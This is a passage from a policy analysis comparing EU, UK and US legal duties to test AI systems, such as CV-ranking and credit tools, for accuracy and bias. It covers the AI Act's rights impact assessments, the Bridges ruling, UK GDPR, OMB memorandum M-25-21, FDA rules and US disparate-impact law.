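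The objection seems stronger for bias than for accuracy. Employers who receive useless shortlists will notice and cancel their contracts, so the firm has a commercial reason to set a demanding accuracy threshold. Applicants harmed by a biased ranking aren't the firm's customers and usually don't know about the bias. Harmonised standards could narrow the firm's choice by specifying how to measure bias, even if they don't set a threshold.

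### The deployer's fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, because the provider's tests can't show what will happen in a particular bank or town hall. The duty covers public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, for all Annex III uses except critical infrastructure. It also covers any organisation that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

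Under Article 27, a private employer in Paris that uses a CV-ranking tool doesn't have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment, but a French ministry using the same tool does. This is odd for applicants, who face the same ranking either way, though data-protection law may still require an assessment from the private employer. Article 27 also covers private companies that provide public services, but it doesn't define "public services", so some companies, such as those that run social housing, may be unsure whether it applies to them.

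The assessment must set out:

- how the deployer will use the system in its own work
- how long and how often it will use it
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect
- the specific harms they could suffer
- how people will oversee the system
- what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

The deployer can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, or one carried out by the provider, and must update it when circumstances change. Since the 2026 amendments, it can also refer to, or copy from, its data protection impact assessment where the two overlap. It must send the results to the market surveillance authority. Public authorities, but not banks and insurers, must also put a summary in the EU database.

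Article 27 doesn't require any measurements, and it doesn't prohibit a deployer from going ahead if the assessment reveals a serious risk. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that helps to enforce the Act, has to write a questionnaire for the assessment. How thorough the assessments are will depend largely on its questions. A draft accompanies the European Commission's November 2026 notice, *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*.

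According to Uuk, the draft follows the structure of Article 27 and comes with a note on which deployers the duty covers. The AI Office drew on advice from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission plans to turn into an automated tool.

The law doesn't prescribe a way to grade the risks. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method for EU-funded researchers, but says it isn't official guidance. According to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026), the assessor rates likelihood and severity on four levels for each right, without numerical scores or an average across rights. A bank using this method couldn't offset a severe risk of discrimination with a low risk to privacy. However, two assessors may disagree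 about what counts as severe, and there is no calculation to settle it.

### Simpler rules for smaller firms

Small and medium-sized enterprises (broadly, firms with fewer than 250 staff) and "small mid-caps" (fewer than 750) can fill in a simplified version of the technical file, which notified bodies must accept. The Commission has to create the form, but the Act sets no deadline.

Small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies can also simplify parts of their quality management system. Before 2026, only the smallest firms could do this. None of these concessions exempts a provider from the tests, because a biased ranking harms an applicant just as much when a small firm built the system.

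### The case for and against the postponement

The EU delayed the duties by 16 months for Annex III uses and by a year for AI in products because standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. Without standards, each provider would have had to devise its own test methods, and might have had to repeat the work if the standards later required different ones. Many would also have had no functioning national authority to consult. The EU concluded that keeping the original date risked a significant and unjustified rise in costs.

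However, the Act never made compliance depend on standards. Under Article 17 and Annex IV, providers that don't use them must explain their own solutions. The delay also favours firms that did little to prepare over those that spent money to meet the original date, and people assessed by these systems must wait longer for the Act's protection.

The exemption for older systems makes the delay worse, because it now also covers recruitment tools launched between August 2026 and December 2027. The EU could have postponed the duties but kept August 2026 as the cut-off for the exemption, so that newer systems would have to comply once the duties began. The practical problems were a good reason to give providers more time, but not to exempt systems launched during that time from the tests.

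| Date | Event | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Article 60 on real-world testing starts to apply | In force |
| 15 January 2027 | Comments close on the rights assessment template | Draft |
| 1 August 2027 | Guidelines due on combining AI Act procedures with those of product-safety law | Commission deadline |
| 2 August 2027 | Commission rules due on limiting AI Act requirements that product-safety law already covers | Commission deadline |
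| 2 September 2027 | Guidance and template due for monitoring plans | Commission deadline |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties start for Annex III uses | Enacted, not yet applicable |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties start for AI in regulated products | Enacted, not yet applicable |

The last two dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are late again.

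## Finding the testing duties in UK law

The AI Act sets out its testing duties in one statute. A British organisation has to look for any testing duties in equality law, data-protection law and the rules of its own industry, and it may find several or almost none. If a London council and a private employer both buy the CV-ranking tool, the council has the clearer duty to check it for bias, because of a court case about police cameras.

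### What *Bridges* requires of public bodies

In 2017 South Wales Police began trials of AFR Locate, a live facial recognition system that compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist. Edward Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged its use on a shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena in March 2018. In *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (Judiciary UK, 2020), the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds of appeal, including one on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

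Bridges argued that the force had never tried to find out whether the software was biased. He didn't claim that it was. The lower court had said that this complaint had "an air of unreality" because nobody had produced firm evidence of bias. The Court of Appeal thought this reasoning was backwards, because the duty exists to stop public bodies from overlooking information they should take into account.

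The force pointed out that two people, including at least one police officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a match. The judges replied that people also misidentify faces. More importantly, having people check each match doesn't show whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others.

The force also relied on an officer's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. People he classed as "white north European" made up 98.5% of the false alerts and 98% of the correct ones. He concluded he had seen no bias, though he had counted only people who triggered alerts. To compare error rates, he also needed to know how many people from each group had walked past the cameras, but the force deleted unmatched faces almost immediately to protect privacy.

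To see why this matters, suppose 100,000 white people and 500 others had walked past. About 205 of the false alerts concerned white people, a rate of 0.2%. The remaining three would give a rate of 0.6% for the others, about three times as high, even though nearly all the false alerts concerned white people. The court accepted that the force couldn't recover the missing figures, but held that the software might still have a built-in bias that "needs to be tested".

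The supplier's evidence didn't help the force either. An employee said that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnicities, but the company wouldn't release the details because it considered them commercially sensitive. The judges found this understandable, but a public body can't delegate its equality duty, so a supplier's secrecy doesn't excuse it from checking. Calling the project a trial is also no excuse, and the judges suggested that gathering information matters even more before and during a trial.

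Under the ruling, a public body must:

- consider the possible effect on equality before it adopts a system, and keep doing so while it uses the system
- take reasonable steps to obtain information that it doesn't have
- satisfy itself about bias, either directly or through independent verification

The ruling specifies no metric, sample size or maximum difference between groups. What is reasonable depends on the context, and the duty "does not require the impossible". A council that uses AI to summarise minutes probably needs to do little, but one that uses it to rank 500 job applicants and rejects 450 without opening their CVs would struggle to defend never having asked how the tool ranks women or ethnic minorities.

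The equality duty also governs only how a public body reaches its decision. A council could test the tool, find a difference between groups, consider it seriously and go ahead without breaching the duty, although it might still lose a discrimination claim. A force that skips the test breaches the duty even if its software turns out to be fair. But the only remedy in *Bridges* was a declaration that the force had acted unlawfully, and the parties agreed that no other was necessary.

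The ruling doesn't cover private firms because section 149 of the Equality Act binds public authorities, and other organisations only when they carry out public functions. A company that runs a prison for the government must comply in that work, but a supermarket choosing its staff need not. The law firm Gowling WLG acknowledges this limit but says courts expect users of facial recognition to satisfy themselves that there will be no bias. For a private firm, this is sensible advice for avoiding a discrimination claim, but *Bridges* doesn't make it a legal duty.

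Police forces may get more specific rules. According to Osborne Clarke, the Police Reform Bill, announced in May 2026, would set out when facial recognition is justified and create an independent body to oversee it.

### Data-protection duties

The private employer's main duty to assess the tool in advance comes from Article 35 of the UK GDPR, which requires a data protection impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. These uses include systematic and extensive evaluation of people, based on automated processing, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Ranking every applicant and rejecting most of them based on the ranking almost certainly qualifies.

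The assessment must describe the processing and its purpose, explain why the processing is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and set out measures to address those risks. The employer must review the assessment when the risk changes, for example when the firm replaces the ranking model. Article 35 does not require any particular test.

*Bridges* shows that a court will examine the content of an assessment. South Wales Police had written one under section 64 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the equivalent provision for law enforcement, on the assumption that its use of facial recognition respected the right to privacy. The court found that the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on watchlists and where to use the cameras. Because the assessment started from a false assumption, it failed to address the risks this discretion created. The Information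 Commissioner also criticised it for ignoring racial and gender bias, but the court treated that complaint as outside the ground of appeal, so *Bridges* doesn't settle whether an impact assessment must cover bias.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules on automated decisions in February 2026. The old Article 22 prohibited significant decisions made solely by automated means, with three exceptions. The new Articles 22A to 22D allow most of these decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, but keep tighter limits on those based on special category data, such as health records. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

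The safeguards apply only to decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so they probably cover the 450 applicants whose CVs nobody opens. They let those applicants challenge a decision but don't require the employer to have tested the tool. Applicants can ask for human intervention only one at a time, but detecting a pattern of discrimination requires comparing the whole group.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, wants stronger rules. Its *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) argues that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" isn't meaningful involvement and that the law needs to be clearer.

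The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data-protection regulator, is due to provide some of that clarity. Its general guidance on AI, which covers bias and statistical accuracy, predates the 2025 Act. In spring 2026 the ICO consulted on guidance about the new automated-decision rules. Guidance shows how the regulator is likely to interpret the law, but it isn't binding. While the 2025 Act was going through Parliament, ministers also promised to require a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts must take such a code into account where it is relevant, though ignoring it is not in itself unlawful. Until the code takes effect, employers have little official help deciding how much testing is enough.

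### Sectors that do require tests

**Medical devices.** The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 cover software with a medical purpose, such as a tool that looks for lung cancer on chest scans. Before selling it in Great Britain, the manufacturer must show that it is safe and performs as intended. The evidence must include a clinical evaluation, which can draw on published studies, the manufacturer's own trials or both. Manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices declare compliance themselves, while an independent approved body examines the evidence for devices in higher classes. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees the system and can act against unsafe products. Northern Ireland follows EU device law.

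Since June 2025, medical device manufacturers in Great Britain have had to follow stricter rules on collecting safety and performance data after sale. The rules on evidence before sale derive from a 1993 EU directive and put some diagnostic software in the lowest risk class, where no outside body checks the tests. The regulator, the MHRA, plans to move much of this software into higher classes, and in September 2025 it set up a national commission to advise on AI in healthcare. The current regulations don't mention algorithmic bias, so a hospital should ask for results by age, sex and ethnicity instead of assuming that an approved product has them.

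**Bank models.** The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the financial soundness of banks, set out its expectations for bank models in supervisory statement SS1/23. They took effect on 17 May 2024 and apply to banks and building societies with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. These firms should list their models, rank them by risk, test them during development, and have people independent of the developers validate them. The PRA also expects the data to be representative and free of inappropriate bias.

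SS1/23 is not binding, so departing from it isn't automatically a breach. But the PRA can question a bank's managers about its models and use its powers under financial services law if weak controls threaten the bank's safety, so in practice a large bank has little freedom to ignore the statement. Its main aim is to protect banks from bad models, but a credit model can predict defaults well and still disadvantage a protected group. The Financial Conduct Authority's Consumer Duty partly fills this gap by requiring firms to monitor whether some groups of retail customers get worse outcomes than others.

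**Self-driving vehicles.** The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to the EU's requirement to both test a system and pass the test. Before a vehicle can legally drive itself under the main scheme, the government must authorise it as capable of doing so "safely and legally". Ministers must write a statement of safety principles for judging this, and the principles must aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers.

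Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government's safety principles must aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This standard is more demanding than matching the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or reckless. It is also difficult to test, because serious crashes are rare and a developer may need evidence from an enormous number of miles. Parliament passed the Act in May 2024, but the government has been aiming to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. It planned a separate permit scheme for earlier passenger pilots.

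| Rule or proposal | What it requires | Legal force | Stage on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sector equality duty | Reasonable enquiries about bias by public bodies | Binding | In force |
| UK GDPR, Article 35 | Written assessment before high-risk use of personal data | Binding | In force |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Safeguards for significant automated decisions | Binding | In force |
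| ICO code on AI and automated decisions | Would explain how to meet data-protection duties | Courts would have to consider it | Promised |
| Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Clinical evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards | Binding | In force; reform of the pre-sale rules planned |
| PRA statement SS1/23 | Testing and independent validation of bank models | Supervisory expectation | In effect |
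| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Proof of safe and legal driving before authorisation | Binding once the scheme starts | Enacted; full scheme planned for late 2027 |
| Police Reform Bill | Would set conditions for police facial recognition | None yet | Proposed |
| Regulating for Growth Bill | Would let firms test products under relaxed rules | None yet | Proposed |

### The dispute over a general AI law

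The government argues that existing law already covers AI at the point of use. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this approach in February 2026 in evidence published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026). He said that organisations face the same liabilities whether they use AI or an older statistical method, and that regulators mostly check compliance after release.

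Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour member of the committee, asked which regulators could block a dangerous system before anyone used it. Narayan cited the 2025 Act's conditions for automated decisions, but this was a weak example because an employer can start using a CV tool without showing the ICO that the tool meets those conditions. Computer Weekly reports that the ICO, the communications regulator Ofcom and the equality regulator have no power to refuse or pre-approve new AI products. Medical device regulation would have been a better example, but it doesn't help people applying for jobs or loans.

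The government's main legislative proposal, the Regulating for Growth Bill, would make real-world testing easier but not compulsory. The Bill, announced in the King's Speech in May 2026, would give regulatory "sandboxes" a basis in statute. A sandbox temporarily relaxes existing rules so that businesses can try out AI products in real settings (Osborne Clarke). Ministers would also gain powers to revise or repeal rules they consider outdated (Bacudo, 2026, *UK sets out Bill to speed AI regulation & sandboxes*).

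A sandbox could produce useful evidence about how recruiters respond to a ranking, but a company with a weak product can stay out of it. The people involved may also lose some legal protection during the test, depending on which rules ministers can suspend. The EU's rules on real-world testing at least require informed consent in most cases.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants compulsory checks. Its report of 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), argues that developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to find faults. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, sets out what the committee wants in an AI Bill:

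- heavier obligations for systems that pose more risk
- approval before anyone provides or uses a system with a high risk of harming human rights
- duties on everyone in the supply chain to look for and prevent harm, graded by their role

The committee regards the EU's AI Act as a possible starting point for the supply-chain duties. The committee's demand for prior approval goes further than the Act does for recruitment software, where providers will mostly assess their own systems. Approval by a regulator would make it harder for a provider to choose a convenient test, but it could create long queues unless the regulator had many more specialists. A scheme that required approval only for the most dangerous uses, and documented tests for the rest, would be easier to run.

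In a debate on 4 June 2026, members of the House of Lords disagreed about whether and how to regulate AI further (Hansard, 2026). Lord Holmes, a Conservative, wanted a cross-sector law and described young applicants whom AI rejects without their knowledge. Baroness Alexander, from Labour, asked whether the government would require tests of high-risk AI before deployment. Lord Harper, a Conservative, preferred a short law requiring existing regulators to apply common principles, without creating one regulator for all AI. Lord Young, also a Conservative, opposed more regulation, arguing that compliance costs favour large companies and that developers already have a commercial incentive to make their products safe.

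Lord Young's point about costs is a good reason to keep the paperwork short for small firms. His argument about incentives works less well for recruitment. His example was Anthropic giving its Mythos model to the government's AI Security Institute for a safety evaluation. A company may cooperate over a model that could help hackers but still have little reason to check whether a CV tool ranks older applicants unfairly.

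Other proposals concern frontier models, the most advanced general-purpose models, rather than particular uses such as recruitment. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, called for a regulator that could compel developers to provide models for testing and set conditions for their release. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including a lack of safety evidence before release and the absence of any power to halt deployment. The AI Security Institute tests some frontier models, but only with the developers' cooperation.

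In July 2024 the government promised legislation for the most powerful models, but still hasn't introduced any. Narayan (2026) wrote in September to the business committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". In its reply to the human rights committee, which Business Quarter dates to 20 November, the government stressed the role of existing regulators. Privacy International complains in *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* that the deadline for a reply passed "with no commitments". It may have written this before the reply appeared, but no timetable for a bill has followed.

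On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement called the Manchester Compact. One of its four principles is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing risks, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham suggested placing these experts inside AI companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The government hopes for agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, though Burnham accepted that some safeguards might have to start sooner.

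A week later the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test frontier models independently before release. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports Reynolds's argument that developers might respond to a British law by withholding their best models. Officials also fear that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American systems if the UK creates a new regulator. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports Reynolds as saying that domestic legislation can't slow down the most advanced AI. Burnham and Reynolds can both be right if other countries adopt the checks at the same time, but until then independent testing in the UK remains voluntary.

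Reynolds's concern is reasonable for frontier models, since a few foreign companies control them and Britain would lose a lot if those companies stayed away. Byrne answers that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Neither minister has shown that the same danger applies to recruitment or credit-scoring software. Its makers will have to test new products for the EU market from December 2027, and a British duty to give customers the test results would give them little reason to leave.

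## Meeting US federal testing rules

The US has no general AI statute, so federal testing duties come from rules for particular fields. In *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, Robles (2026) reported in September that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. A private employer in New York that buys the CV-ranking tool has no federal duty to test it, but a federal agency that buys the same tool may have one.

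### AI used by federal agencies

The broadest rule applies to the government itself. In April 2025, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum known as M-25-21. The memorandum requires agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI. It doesn't cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies are exempt from the testing duties.

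AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action that significantly affects rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that certain uses are high-impact, such as diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects and screening job applicants. An agency can decide that one of these uses is not high-impact, but an official must explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer.

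Before using a high-impact system, the agency must:

- test it in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use
- write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, data, costs and possible effects on privacy and civil rights
- have the assessment reviewed by someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system
- obtain the signature of the official who accepts the risk

Afterwards the agency must monitor the system, train its operators and, where appropriate, give the people affected a human review and a chance to appeal.

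As in *Bridges*, a vendor's secrecy does not excuse an agency from testing. If the agency can't inspect the model, it must either query the system and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. Querying the system is safer because the agency doesn't have to trust the vendor to run the test properly.

OMB sets no minimum accuracy and doesn't expressly require agencies to compare error rates between groups. Agencies must look for possible civil-rights violations, but they choose how. Small, short pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer approves them. That officer can also waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical operations, but must review the waiver every year and report it to OMB.

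An agency that doesn't comply must stop using the AI. However, the memorandum gives the public no rights, so a person harmed by an untested system can't sue under it. Enforcement depends on OMB and on the agencies themselves.

### How agencies met the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. They reported 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that about 12% were high-impact and that agencies had exempted another 110 that OMB presumes to be high-impact. That is roughly one exemption for every four high-impact uses.

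For *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop, a news site covering government technology, asked 28 agencies about the deadline. The Department of Veterans Affairs said it had complied, and its inventory gave details for 90 high-impact uses. The department had retired four others or moved them back to development. NASA said its only high-impact system had the right safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact. Several departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not published an update. Agencies rarely used waivers.

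The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in late July. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department's border agency had downgraded a traveller-identity tool without giving a reason and deleted the information about the tool's safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot" status, although the tool had been operating since September 2025. ICE also retired a résumé-screening tool it had introduced in January. *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (Levinson-Waldman and Stafford, 2026) argues that the department and ICE have failed to meet even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

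Some downgrades are probably correct, since an AI office assistant that drafts emails rarely decides anyone's rights. But reclassifying a system takes much less work than testing it, and without published reasons outsiders can't tell which downgrades are justified. The Small Business Administration reported no high-impact uses at all. In September its inspector general told the agency to classify its AI uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

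Whether hiring software counts as high-impact depends on the words "principal basis". The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, advised agencies in August that software for screening or ranking applicants typically isn't high-impact if an official independently reviews the evidence. Under OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), the official's own judgement must supply the reasons for the decision, so formal approval alone isn't enough. An agency that used the CV tool without opening the low-ranked applications would therefore have to test it or obtain a waiver.

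OPM thinks agencies have been too cautious and that avoiding AI may be making federal hiring slower and worse. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a campaign group, replied in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that a tool's summaries and recommendations can strongly affect a decision and still go untested. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her criterion would be harder to evade but would also cover many trivial tools. To find out how much a summary matters, an agency could have some officials assess the same applications without it and compare the decisions.

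### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to produce evidence before they sell most diagnostic software. The usual route for AI is 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. For example, a manufacturer might show that its lung cancer software finds as many cancers as the older product, with no more false alarms. New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device go through a separate review called De Novo. The highest-risk devices need full approval, which usually requires clinical trials.

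Clearance is a limited test of quality because matching an older product doesn't prove that patients do better. The FDA encourages manufacturers to report results by age, sex and ethnicity. Its guidance isn't binding, but the agency can ask for more data before it clears a device.

A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new submission. Since 2022, a manufacturer has been able to avoid this by having a predetermined change control plan authorised beforehand. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will test them and assesses their risks. For example, the lung-cancer company could plan to retrain its software on images from a new scanner, and to release the update under the plan only if it still catches at least 92% of cancers with false alarms for no more than 5% of healthy patients. The manufacturer proposes the pass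 mark, as under the EU's AI Act, but the US regulator reviews it before the update.

The FDA narrowed its oversight of some software in January 2026. By law, certain tools that advise doctors aren't medical devices if the doctor can independently review the basis for the advice. Under its revised guidance, the FDA also generally won't enforce device rules against some tools that offer a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. Software that analyses scans is still a device. Companies that sell a device without the clearance it needs risk warning letters, seizure of the product and court orders to stop sales.

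### Health-care decision tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which include almost all hospitals. Its implementing rule, 45 CFR 92.210, covers tools that support decisions about patient care, from AI systems to paper flowcharts. Since 1 May 2025, hospitals and other covered organisations have had to make reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one.

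For example, an older formula for kidney function adjusted its result for Black patients, which made their kidneys look healthier and could delay a transplant. A hospital that found this formula in its software could switch to a version without the adjustment.

The rule doesn't require a statistical test, and the duty to search depends on a tool's inputs. A tool that predicts patients' needs from past spending could underestimate the needs of groups with less access to care, even if race isn't an input. Using it could still break the general ban on discrimination. A hospital that checked only the inputs would miss the problem, so a careful hospital would also compare the tool's results across groups.

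The Department of Health and Human Services can investigate complaints and ultimately withdraw federal funding, and patients can sue. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the gender identity parts of the 2024 rule but left the duty on decision tools in place.

### Home valuation software

Since 1 October 2025, mortgage lenders and companies that turn mortgages into securities have had to follow quality-control standards when they use automated models to value people's main homes. Six federal agencies wrote the rule. Companies must have policies and controls designed to:

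- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
- protect against manipulation of data
- avoid conflicts of interest
- require random-sample testing and reviews
- comply with non-discrimination laws

A lender could meet the fourth requirement by picking 200 recent sales at random and comparing each price with the model's estimate. Random selection matters because a sample of similar suburban houses would miss errors on unusual homes. The rule doesn't set a sample size, a maximum error or a testing schedule.

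Congress listed the first four requirements, and the agencies added the fifth. The fifth doesn't prescribe a bias test, but comparing errors between neighbourhoods is an obvious way to check for bias. Suppose estimates average 1% below the sale price in mostly white areas and 6% below in mostly Black areas. A $300,000 home would be undervalued on average by $3,000 in a mostly white area and $18,000 in a mostly Black area, which could reduce the amount a buyer can borrow.

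Banking regulators enforce the rule against banks. The Federal Trade Commission, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and state attorneys general can enforce it against other companies.

### Bank models

On 17 April 2026, the three main US banking regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on bank models with a weaker version. Under the 2011 guidance, they expected banks to test their models and have independent staff validate them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, still recommends testing, validation and monitoring in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). But the bulletin sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank simply for not following it. They can still act under general banking law if a bad model makes a bank unsafe.

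The new guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly, although this is also a reason to test them carefully. The regulators plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI. For now, large British banks face more pressure to validate their models than large American banks do.

| Rule | Who must act | What is required, and when | Consequence of failure | Status on 6 December 2026 |
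|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-25-21 | Federal agencies | Testing and impact assessment before use; monitoring afterwards | Agency must stop using the system | In force |
| FDA device rules | Manufacturers | Evidence before sale, depending on risk | Warnings, seizure or court orders | In force |
| 45 CFR 92.210 | Health organisations with federal funding | Continuing efforts to find and reduce discrimination risks | Investigation, loss of funding or lawsuits | In force |
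| Home valuation rule | Mortgage lenders and securitisers | Controls, including random-sample testing | Action by regulators or states | In force |
| Bank model guidance | Banks, mainly large ones | Recommended testing and validation | None for departing from the guidance | In effect; not binding |

### Employment and credit law

Private employers can be held liable for discrimination but have no duty to test their systems. In a disparate-impact case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the applicant must first show that a particular practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. An employer that shows this can still lose if it refused to adopt an equally useful alternative that would have done less harm.

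An employer can compare selection rates to see whether it is likely to face a claim, and run a validation study to see whether its AI tool's scores predict performance at work. The *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which federal agencies issued in 1978, describe both methods and include the "four-fifths rule" for comparing selection rates.

Testing a tool before using it on real applicants is safer. Title VII prohibits employers from adjusting test scores by race. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven, which had thrown out a firefighters' promotion exam after seeing the results by race. An employer that finds a problem during development can remove an irrelevant criterion before anyone's job depends on it.

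The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. It also requires them to give rejected applicants specific reasons, so a lender has to understand how its credit model reaches decisions. For decades, Regulation B, which implements the Act, recognised disparate-impact claims. The CFPB removed that recognition in a rule it finalised in April 2026, which took effect in July.

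Intentional discrimination in lending remains illegal, including the deliberate use of a neutral criterion as a substitute for race. Courts can disagree with the CFPB's reading of the Act, but lenders that relied on the regulation in good faith may have a defence. Mortgage lenders face a greater risk because the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015.

### The retreat from disparate impact

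In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has since stopped investigating disparate-impact claims, and the Federal Trade Commission has also given up such cases.

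On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's interpretation of disparate impact, including the 1978 guidelines, is unconstitutional. The office said statistics should serve as evidence of intentional discrimination. According to CWC's *DOJ Opinion Letter Questions EEOC Disparate Impact Framework and Uniform Guidelines* (2026), employers would only have to show that a practice reasonably serves a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests would be presumed job-related. JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026) reports that the office also called the guidelines' validation process "incomprehensible".

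OPM has since removed the guidelines from its federal hiring regulations but still requires hiring methods to be job-related. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

The administration argues that liability for unequal results pushes employers to think about race when they should be judging merit. An employer that fears a lawsuit might, for example, drop a useful test because one group scores lower. Critics reply that the law applies a reasonable standard to any hiring method. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026), former EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows writes that the standard is whether the method measures what the job requires. She warns that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer can't explain.

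The administration's concern is reasonable where employers simply try to balance the numbers, but the law lets them keep a test they can justify. Burrows's argument is particularly strong for AI, because a rule against only intentional discrimination would miss much of the bias that models learn from past hiring.

### Why private lawsuits still matter

The Justice Department's opinion doesn't bind the courts, and Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. Crowell & Moring warns that employers can still be liable. Applicants must file a complaint with the EEOC before they sue, but they can sue even if the agency doesn't investigate. Title VII protects employers that rely in good faith on certain written EEOC interpretations, but this protection doesn't cover reliance on a Justice Department opinion.

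The best-known case concerns Workday, whose software many employers use to process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says that employers using the software rejected him for more than 100 jobs. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday denies that its tools discriminate.

In July 2024 a federal court in California let Mobley's disparate-impact claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, a software company can be liable for rejecting applicants for jobs at other companies. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period covered. Neither ruling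 decided whether the software discriminated.

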